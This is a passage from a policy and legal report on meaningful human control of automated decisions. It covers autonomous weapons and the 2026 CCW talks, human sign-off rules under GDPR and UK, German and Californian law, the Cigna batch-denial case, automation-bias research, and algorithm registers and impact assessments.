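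Both examples resemble real practice. According to the Red Cross, armed forces have for years used defensive guns that fire at incoming missiles under human supervision. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* notes that operators who approve strikes often have little time and incomplete information, and that the way a system presents information can bias them. It therefore describes merely having an operator "in the kill chain" as too loose a requirement. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that some systems operate at a pace and scale far beyond what a human supervisor can follow.

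### Why the theory does not reserve tasks for people

The tracking and tracing conditions can therefore rule out a particular system, but only until someone corrects the fault. Suppose engineers built a drone that reliably recognised children, wounded soldiers and people trying to surrender, and a commander understood it well and accepted responsibility for its use. The drone could satisfy both conditions and still choose and kill its own targets.

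Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not think that delegating a decision to a machine in itself removes human responsibility. They also list, among the objections to autonomous weapons, the view that it is wrong to let a machine, however advanced, control whether a human being lives or dies. Their two conditions do not include that objection. They present the conditions as necessary but not sufficient, so a person who accepts both can still oppose the improved drone, but needs a separate reason.

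Someone could try to build that reason into the theory. A system has to respond to the *relevant* human reasons, and one of these might be that a person should decide on each killing. No weapon that chose its own targets could respond to that reason. The argument is valid, but it depends entirely on its moral premise, and anyone who rejects that premise will conclude that the drone passes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people can disagree about whether a system meets the tracking condition because they disagree about which values it should follow.

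Other scholars stay closer to Article 36's original demand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Mary Ellen O'Connell and Peter Asaro, who insist that a person must decide to start each attack shortly before it happens. They also cite Mark Roorda, who thinks NATO's existing procedures for planning and choosing targets preserve meaningful control. Only O'Connell and Asaro's view would always reserve a step for a person.

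### Attempts to measure control

The theory is hard to apply, even as a test of systems, until someone decides how responsive a system must be. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, began to turn tracking into design requirements for cars that can switch between human and automatic driving. They distinguished reasons close to an action, such as the need to brake now, from more distant ones, such as the plan to get home safely. A car can respond correctly to every reason to brake or merge and still drive in a way that defeats the plan.

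Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues then proposed four properties that engineers could look for:

1. The system has explicit moral limits on where and how it may operate, and it keeps to them.
2. The people and the system have compatible pictures of the situation and of each other.
3. The people have enough ability and authority to control the system to match their responsibility.
4. What the system does is linked to the actions of people who know that they are responsible.

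In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) used these properties to study 24 drivers in a simulator. The car held a steady 50 km/h and partly steered itself while overtaking slower traffic. In every automated trial, the researchers made the car steer towards a motorcyclist without warning, so the driver had to intervene to prevent a crash. In one arrangement, the driver and the automation turned the wheel at the same time. In the other, the automation gave way when the driver pushed hard enough and took over again after the driver relaxed. Each driver completed four trials with each arrangement and afterwards rated statements such as "I felt responsible for the driving task" from 1 to 10.

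The more the driver and the automation pulled against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood their intentions. Drivers also reported less control when the car resisted them, and more when it gently nudged the wheel in the direction they already wanted. This suggests that engineers could detect one sign of poor control from steering data, without interviewing drivers.

George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary evidence for their method, since the drivers were all aged 23 to 36 and came from one university's community. People can also feel in control without being in control. A driver may feel that a car understands her until it fails to detect a motorcyclist, and a benefits caseworker may feel responsible for decisions that he never properly examines. A correlation cannot show how much control is enough, so someone would have to choose a threshold, as Santander's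 researchers chose 0.70.

### Rules given in advance to AI agents

AI agents make the problem harder because they take many small actions in pursuit of a goal. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. She would lose the time the agent was supposed to save if she approved every reply, but she could miss what mattered to her in particular messages if she only checked overall patterns now and then.

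Baum and colleagues propose that the user of an AI agent exercise control before it starts, by writing down rules, values and the conditions under which it must stop and ask her. For instance, she might forbid it to reveal unpublished results and require it to consult her before answering a journalist. Afterwards she inspects its logs and justifications and revises the instructions. In their view, this lets the agent track her more distant reasons, such as her commitment to confidentiality, although she never sees most of its actions.

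On tracing, Baum and colleagues argue that the person who instructs an agent must answer for what it does even if she was not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had warned that it can be unfair to hold people legally responsible when they lacked the relevant knowledge and control. The two positions are compatible if answering means explaining oneself to the people affected rather than accepting punishment. But her explanation will be worth little if she did not understand what her instructions would lead the agent to do. Baum and colleagues themselves discuss the danger that rules set in advance create an illusion of control.

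This approach suits work whose mistakes someone can correct, such as a badly worded email. It suits a lethal strike much less well, because inspecting the logs afterwards can't undo a death. The research leader can also use it to record a decision not to automate, for example by instructing the agent never to reject a student's application without her. But she has to choose for herself which decisions require her involvement.

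### Rules that exclude a machine

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to draw up part of such a list for weapons. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Such a weapon reacts when its sensors detect something that matches a general profile, such as the shape or heat of a type of vehicle. The person who activates it therefore does not know exactly what it will strike, when, or where. The definition covers simple mines as well as weapons that use AI.

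The ICRC proposes a treaty that would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and limit the rest:

- It would ban weapons whose workings and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain.
- It would ban weapons designed or used to target people directly.
- It would limit all others by type of target, duration, area and scale. They could operate only where no civilians or civilian objects were present, and a person would have to supervise them effectively and be able to intervene and switch them off.

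The ban on unpredictable weapons resembles tracking and tracing, and a manufacturer could avoid it by making a weapon easier to understand. The ban on targeting people differs because it has no exception for accurate weapons, so the improved drone that recognises surrender would still break it.

| Weapon | Tracking and tracing | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Drone with a hurried operator who approves each strike | fails | outside the definition, because a person intervenes |
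| Drone with an informed operator who has time to refuse | can pass | outside the definition |
| Ship's gun that fires at missiles over an empty sea | can pass | allowed within limits |
| Drone that chooses and kills people, with reliable recognition of surrender | can pass | banned |

The ICRC's proposal rules out the improved drone, which the theory could approve. It doesn't cover the drone with the hurried operator, which the theory rejects, because that drone falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. The proposal also doesn't cover software that only helps people choose targets, although the existing laws of war still apply to its use. A government that wanted to ensure that people actually make the decisions to kill would need both tests.

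The ICRC argues for banning anti-personnel autonomous weapons on grounds of both performance and principle. Its performance argument is that a person's legal protection can change moments before a strike, and a machine may fail to notice. Better sensors would weaken this argument. Its argument of principle is that people must judge whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that judgement to a machine. If states adopted the ban, it would apply whichever argument they had accepted, but a government that had accepted only the performance argument might later want to reopen the ban.

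In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They attached no condition about how well a machine performs, so the commitment reads as a refusal in principle to automate the decision. It covers only that decision, leaving both countries free to use AI to detect an attack or prepare options.

However, the two presidents made a political statement, which does not bind their countries as a treaty would. They did not define human control or provide a way to check it. A leader with a few minutes to respond to an AI-generated warning would satisfy a literal reading of the commitment, yet might be in much the same position as the drone's operator.

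### Is existing law enough?

Some states think no new rules are necessary. In 2013 the British Foreign Office minister Alistair Burt told parliament that existing humanitarian law was sufficient to regulate autonomous weapons, so the government had no plans to call for a ban. Russia took a similar position in 2026. Humanitarian law already requires armed forces, whatever technology they use, to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and to take precautions. A supporter of this position could add that a ban might prohibit a future weapon that would kill fewer civilians than frightened soldiers do.

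The ICRC agrees that existing law applies and already prohibits weapons that nobody can reliably direct at a military target. But it argues that states need to spell out what the law requires. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon must judge in advance whether every strike it might make while active would be lawful. According to the ICRC, that is possible only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

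Article 36 objected that no formula gives the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive, so someone has to make a moral judgement, and that the law develops as people argue over such judgements. The Ministry of Defence had treated this as a difficult technical problem. In 2011 it expected suitable AI in less than 15 years, a period that has now ended. If Article 36 is right, a person would still need to make the judgement even if the machines improved.

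Existing law can prohibit a particular weapon or attack, but as the British ministry reads it, the law does not require a person to make the decision. Supporters of a ban want to add that requirement, or at least to prohibit the weapons for which the lack of a human decision matters most.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have been negotiating an outline of new rules for several years. In 2023 the CCW's members asked a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, produced a draft and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 supported it, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support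 elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, also reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October.

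The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and according to Jurist, a legal news service, opposition from major military powers including the United States and Russia blocked the mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs the technology. It also cited its earlier paper calling for a balance between humanitarian concerns and states' defence interests.

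Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, counts 98 states as supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 more cautiously, as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Even on that reading, support has grown a great deal since November 2015, when, according to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sources, nine states favoured a pre-emptive ban.

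The parties agreed that the expert group should draft an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and they will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the agreement a significant step forward. Campaigners called it the lowest common denominator, and the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

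Both assessments are reasonable. The parties have moved from discussing elements to drafting an instrument, but the procedure still puts the whole burden of proof on those who want to prohibit a weapon. A single objecting state can block a binding ban, and while the talks continue each government can develop autonomous weapons within existing law. The states that want a ban could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997, though the United States and Russia never joined that treaty.

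## When does a human sign-off mean that a decision was not automated?

Caseworkers, loan officers and managers, like the drone operator who has ten seconds to approve each strike, approve what a model recommends. Sometimes they study the case first, and sometimes they only glance at a screen. Their approval matters legally because several laws restrict decisions that a machine makes alone but apply less strictly, or not at all, when a person takes part. An organisation can therefore try to avoid the restrictions with a nominal sign-off, in which someone approves the result without really examining it or without the power to change it. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) credits the researcher Ben Wagner with naming this practice "quasi-automation".

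### Article 22 and the credit score

The EU's main rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give their side, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

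The leading interpretation is the judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates how likely a person is to repay a loan. A lender refused a woman, identified as OQ, a loan after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

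The court held that a score can itself be the decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low. The judges reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could be left without protection. The agency would owe her no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score. They also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, so scoring of this kind is unlawful unless an exception covers it.

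Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling rests on a factual finding about how banks behave. If lenders treated a low score as one consideration among several and often lent anyway, the same score would probably not be a decision. Whether a score counts as a decision does not depend on its accuracy. The reasoning also casts some doubt on Amsterdam's statement that Smart Check involved no automated decision-making. If employees had agreed with nearly every flag, and if an investigation affects an applicant significantly, a court might have treated the model's label as the decision.

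Regulators can apply Article 22 most easily when no person took part in the decision. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 because its software had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The French regulator, CNIL, worked on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority found no human intervention. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Uber is appealing and says people now take part in these decisions. If so, any future dispute will be about how closely those people review the decisions. The fine came six years after the case began with a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers.

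In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a wider package called the Digital Omnibus. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop the change. EU governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but talks on a final law could not start until the European Parliament had settled its own, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

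### Britain's looser rule and stricter test

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework built on safeguards. A British organisation may now fully automate most significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

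Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The fullest account of that phrase is the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator. The person involved should:

- assess the decision at a point when doing so can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
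- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors on which the decision rests.

The person must do this for every decision, before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because nobody looks at the decisions in between. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count either. In the ICO's example of a decision that is not automated, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning.

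The ICO's test concerns the reviewer's work, while the SCHUFA ruling concerns how far the score determines the outcome. The two could give different results for a loan officer who reads every file carefully and nearly always agrees with the score. The officer would meet the ICO's criteria, but the pattern of refusals would be much like the one the European court relied on in its ruling.

Britain's approach weakens one reason to pretend that a human made the decision. An organisation that can't afford real review may admit that the decision is automated and offer the safeguards instead. But the safeguards are required only for solely automated decisions, so a firm that passes off a nominal sign-off as meaningful involvement avoids both the review and the safeguards. The regulator's draft impact assessment, ICO (2026), notes evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.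 The final guidance was still forthcoming on 13 November, according to the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

Article 22D also lets ministers make regulations, subject to a vote in parliament, that declare whether human involvement is meaningful in a described type of case. The same statute requires much less human involvement in decisions by the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result. A decision that a supervisor could have stopped would therefore not count as entirely automated, even if the supervisor never reviewed it.

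### Reserving discretion for officials

Germany restricts full automation by type of task. Under section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may issue an administrative act entirely by machine only if a legal provision permits it and the act involves no discretion or margin of judgement. For example, an authority could let software calculate a fixed fee, but not decide alone whether hardship justifies waiving it.

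Of the laws discussed here, this one comes closest to a decision not to automate, because it bars full automation of discretionary acts by default, however good the software becomes. But tax and social security have their own rules, and a German welfare authority may fully automate a benefit decision unless something about the case calls for an official to handle it. The restriction also covers only *fully* automated acts, so an official's approval may formally take a discretionary decision outside the rule even if the official never read it.

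By contrast, Dutch lawyers treat the choice to use algorithms as part of an authority's own discretion, so no general law authorises it (Verboeket and van den Brink 2026, *Netherlands*). The Tax Administration and the education agency issue large numbers of rule-based decisions without human involvement. In a 2018 survey, many other authorities emphasised that a civil servant always reviewed or further investigated an algorithm's output before a decision. These are the authorities' own reports, and they do not show how carefully civil servants reviewed the output.

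### What California requires of an employer

California's No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the statute's text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), it covers systems that use AI, machine learning, statistics or data analytics to produce a score, classification or recommendation that assists or replaces human discretion. An employer may not use such a system to break employment or civil rights law, to infer a protected characteristic, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and punish them for it. An employer also may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone.

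An employer that relies *primarily* on the system must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the human cannot do so, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer must not use it. The employee receives a written notice that the employer relied primarily on a system and that a person reviewed the result. The employee can also ask for a description of the data about them.

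The bill's weak point is that the reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data that produced it, instead of consulting personnel files, colleagues or witnesses. Suppose a worker's scanner is idle for 40 minutes while the worker looks after an injured colleague, and a warehouse system recommends dismissal. A manager who opens the scanner log will find the idle time and can record that the data support the recommendation, but the log will not show why the scanner was idle. The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) records that in June the bill still required the human reviewer to investigate independently, but the legislature removed that wording before passing it.

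SB 947 might change little in a case like Amazon's. In a 2018 letter about a dismissed warehouse worker in Baltimore, the company's lawyer wrote that its system automatically generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". SmarterArticles recounts that Amazon denied dismissing anyone automatically and said supervisors could override the process. Amazon had dismissed about 300 people for inefficiency in roughly a year at a site with about 2,500 full-time staff. Under SB 947, a supervisor's unused power to override would no longer be enough, because a person would have to act before the dismissal, but that person could meet the requirement by checking the productivity log.

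Employers may still use automated systems to track, score and rank their staff, and the duty to corroborate does not extend to hiring, pay or shifts. Earlier versions of the rule protected "workers" and covered account deactivation, while the final rule covers the discipline and dismissal of "employees". Drivers like Uber's would probably not be covered if the law treated them as contractors.

The penalty is $500 per violation, which a large employer could easily afford, and only public authorities can enforce the law. Its burden of proof could still matter a good deal. Once someone shows that an employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. A company without records of what its reviewers did would struggle to prove either. Newsom also signed AB 1883, which has an exception for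 safety but otherwise bars workplace surveillance tools that use AI to infer employees' emotions, even if a human reviewer agrees with the output.

### A signature every 1.2 seconds

The best-known case of mass sign-off comes from the American health insurer Cigna. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported in ProPublica that Cigna used a system called PxDx to flag claims whose diagnosis was not one that Cigna accepted for the test or treatment. Cigna's doctors then rejected the flagged claims in batches, without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

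Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple code-matching technology, not AI, and that it sped up payment for routine procedures. It also said that the reviews took place after treatment and so denied nobody care.

The reply has some force, because if the rule is only that diagnosis A does not justify test B, a doctor adds little by applying it again, and software may apply it more consistently. But patients still received the bills, and a patient's file might have contained a good reason for the test. If no judgement was necessary, Cigna could have argued openly that such rejections did not need a doctor. Its use of doctors' signatures implied that someone had exercised medical judgement on each claim, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds.

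### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Reviewers with more time may still miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers deliberately gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main set.

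| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group went wrong on more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong.

Training in AI does not remove the problem either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Half of them received correct advice in all six cases, and the other half received advice with deliberate mistakes in three. Average scores were 85% with correct advice and 73% with the flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. No group worked without advice, so we can't tell from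 the trial how much of the gap came from being misled and how much from losing good advice.

Other studies are more encouraging. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and found that participants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert, though this does not mean that they checked either one well. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault made a child-welfare tool show some wrong risk scores to the staff who screen calls about possible neglect. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that the staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

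The call screeners had an advantage over Cigna's doctors because they had information about the family besides the score. Workload also matters. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which SmarterArticles cites, found that people become complacent about automation when they have several tasks to do at once. People can catch a machine's mistakes in some working conditions, but a law that only requires a reviewer does not create those conditions.

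Review can also make good recommendations worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. Organizations usually adopt a system because it outperforms the staff who would then have to correct it, so this finding is a problem for laws that require human review.

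### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect. The policies also do harm. They make flawed or controversial algorithms seem acceptable, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the human in charge. They also shift blame from the officials who bought the system to the clerk who approved its output. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the clerk's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

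Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that an algorithm suits the task and produce empirical evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review this justification, and the agency could proceed only with their approval. Unlike a rule that requires a signature, this procedure can end in a decision not to automate, either because the task is unsuitable or because the agency cannot show that reviewers catch the algorithm's errors.

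One objection is that Green demands evidence from supporters of automation that few offices could produce about their own caseworkers. Applicants are worse off if an agency keeps a poor human process because it cannot prove that reviewers would supervise a better automated one. But this objection does not show that a sign-off provides real oversight. If reviewers do not catch errors, the agency would in effect be installing the algorithm alone, so it should compare the algorithm's unsupervised performance with that of its staff.

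It is also unclear what evidence would be enough. Results from radiologists are weak evidence about benefit caseworkers, so an agency would have to test its own reviewers on its own files with the system it plans to use. An agency that wants the system will be tempted to test reviewers when their workload is light. Outsiders can object to such a test during public review if the agency publishes how it ran the test.

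### How to tell whether a person decided

The ICO's criteria, the cases and the experiments suggest five things that an office should check before it describes a decision as human.

| Condition | What the office should find out | Sign of a nominal sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long reviewers spend on a case, compared with staff who decide without the model | A file takes 12 minutes to read and reviewers approve it in 20 seconds |
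| Information | Whether reviewers see relevant facts that the model did not use | They see only the label, or only the data behind it |
| Competence | Whether they could decide the case alone and know the model's typical mistakes | They have never handled a case without it |
| Authority | Whether they can overturn the result without harming their own position | Each disagreement counts against a productivity target |
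| Overturning | How often they reject a recommendation, and whether they are right to | They approve recommendations that the office knows to be wrong |

A sign-off usually does not make a decision human if the reviewer lacked the time to read the file or the authority to change the result. The importance of the other conditions depends more on the task. For example, a reviewer who sees only the model's own data might still spot an arithmetic mistake, but could not discover that someone's address kept changing because of a violent partner.

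The rate of overturning is the easiest of these to count and the hardest to interpret. Hennis suggests that reviewers should reach a different outcome often enough to prove that the route is real. Yet a low rate may mean that reviewers approve everything, or that the model is seldom wrong. It may also mean that staff have learned to think as the model does, or that the office sends them only the clear cases. Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 20 are wrong:

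| Reviewer | Recommendations overturned | Of those, actually wrong | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every mistake | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Overturns 2% at random | 20 | about 0.4 | about 39 |
| Distrusts the model | 100 | 18 | 84 |

The perfect reviewer and the random one overturn recommendations at the same rate, but the random one nearly doubles the number of mistakes. The distrustful reviewer would look the most independent but does the most damage. An office that set a target for disagreement would push its staff to act like the reviewers in the bottom two rows. If the model made only one mistake in 1,000 recommendations, the perfect reviewer would overturn only that one, and the rate would barely distinguish that reviewer from someone who never looked.

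The office can learn more by planting recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many its reviewers catch. It has to keep those recommendations from taking effect, and it should plant them rarely and without warning, since people who expect a test read more carefully. It can also have staff decide a random sample of real cases before they see the model's output. If these decisions often differ from the model's, but staff almost never disagree with the model once they have seen its answer, they are probably deferring to it. Both checks take staff time that the model was supposed to save. An office that can't spare that time has no good basis for telling applicants that a person decided, and should give them the notice and the right to contest that it would owe them for an automated decision.

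## What do public registers and impact assessments show about decisions not to automate?

Algorithm registers are public lists in which authorities describe the algorithms they use, are developing or have retired. A benefit applicant can sometimes use one to check whether a model took part in a decision. An office's decision not to automate a task appears in a register only if the office had already described a system there before giving it up.

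### What a register entry contains

Entries in the Dutch Algorithm Register follow a standard form. The authority describes the algorithm's purpose, the case for using it, the data, what staff do with the output, how it manages the risks, and which impact assessments it carried out. It also gives start and end dates and a status, such as "in development", "in use" or "out of use". The form has no heading for who ended a system or why.

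The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) counted 1,450 descriptions on 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 in July 2025. Authorities had classified 41 as high-risk AI systems and 653 as "impactful", meaning they affect citizens or organisations. Most of the rest were minor tools, such as software that blacks out names in documents. Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions, while Zwolle had joined the register without publishing any. The dashboard counts entries by category and organisation but not by status, so it doesn't show how many systems authorities have stopped using.

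The register had large gaps when the national audit office, the Algemene Rekenkamer, examined it for *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024). Auditors asked 70 central government organisations which AI systems they used or had experimented with in the past five years. The organisations named 433, of which only 22, or 5%, were in the register, though not all of them had to be. Of the 433 systems, 141 had ended. Even if all 22 registered systems were among those, at least 119 ended systems were not in the register.

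The organisations supplied these figures themselves, and the auditors did not verify them. The register has grown since, but ministries have found it hard to list their own algorithms. In Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2025), the education minister told parliament that the ministry's inventory was unfinished and its organisations had registered five algorithms so far. The minister expected them to register all impactful ones by 1 July 2026.

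Britain and the United States keep comparable lists. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which dates from 2021, also covers the process that a tool replaced and the alternatives the authority considered. American federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses that give the stage of each, including retirement. Under 2025 guidance from the White House budget office, agencies must stop using a high-impact system that lacks certain minimum safeguards, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. In all three countries, the record starts from a system, so a ministry that turns down a vendor at the first meeting has nothing to register.

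### Can an impact assessment end in "no"?

Authorities often carry out an impact assessment before they deploy a system, while they could still decide not to. Under the Canadian federal government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department answers a questionnaire about the planned system. The system gets points for its effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, among other things, and its total as a share of the maximum determines its impact level.

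| Level | Score | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | up to 25% | the system may make it | none |
| II | 26–50% | the system may make it | none |
| III | 51–75% | a person must make it | the department's most senior official |
| IV | 76–100% | a person must make it | the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

No score prohibits a system outright, although the Treasury Board can withhold approval at Level IV. At Levels III and IV, however, the questionnaire does return "no" to full automation, and it does so however accurate the system is. Under the Santander protocol, heavy regulatory exposure led to a machine under supervision, but in Canada a severe effect on people leaves the decision with a person. (The rule achieves little if that person merely signs.)

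A department can sometimes avoid this requirement by adding safeguards. If it earns at least 80% of the points available for measures such as consultation and data checks, its impact score falls by 15%. A system that scored 55% would then drop from Level III to Level II, and the department could let it decide alone. Consultation may improve a system, but it doesn't make losing a benefit matter less to the claimant. The department also answers the questions itself, so it is tempted to answer generously, as is a Santander manager who wants to automate.

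The Dutch human rights assessment, known as IAMA, is a guide to a structured discussion and has no score. Researchers at Utrecht University wrote it for the interior ministry in 2021. A team of officials, lawyers and data specialists discusses why they want the algorithm, what data it would use and what staff would do with the output. The team then identifies the fundamental rights at stake and asks, for each one, how serious the infringement would be, whether the algorithm would achieve its aim, whether something less intrusive would work, and whether the aim justifies the harm.

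A team that answers candidly can conclude that it should not proceed. But the organisation that wants the algorithm also answers the questions, and the assessment gives no outsider the power to overrule its answers. Authorities can also choose another method. The Algemene Rekenkamer found no government-wide instrument for assessing AI risks, and one organisation had decided that IAMA did not suit its system and used its own framework. For 155 of the 287 systems in use or on trial, organisations had not assessed the risks or did not know whether they had.

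Data protection law provides a stronger way to refuse automation. Under the GDPR, an organisation must consult the regulator before it starts processing personal data if its data protection impact assessment shows a high risk that it cannot reduce. The regulator can then forbid the processing. However, an organisation does not have to consult the regulator if it considers its own safeguards sufficient.

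### Bans, assessments and registration under the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, however accurate the system is. For example, nobody may use AI to predict from profiling alone whether a person will commit a crime, or to infer employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. A manager may still guess that an employee is unhappy, so the Act in effect reserves judging employees' emotions for people, apart from those exceptions.

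In 2026 the EU added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. These bans aim to prevent such material from being made at all, not to reserve the task for people. Whether a system is banned depends partly on how the provider designs it. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider may sell an image generator meant for other purposes if it has adequate safeguards against producing such material.

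Article 27 applies to high-risk systems, which include those that assess who may receive benefits. Before first using one, a public body must describe whom the system will affect, how it could harm them, how people will supervise it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. The body must send the results to a regulator but does not need approval, and Article 27 does not require it to abandon a system with grave risks. The 2026 amendments let public bodies reuse parts of their data protection assessments and instruct the EU's AI Office to prepare a template questionnaire, including an automated tool. A public body could complete the questionnaire without discussing whether to use the system.

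Article 49 of the EU AI Act requires providers to register most high-risk systems in an EU database, and public authorities to register their use of them. The database covers systems that somebody intends to use, so it can't record decisions not to automate.

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 5, original bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 5, bans on sexual images without consent and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
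| Article 27, assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 49, registration | 2 December 2027 in practice |

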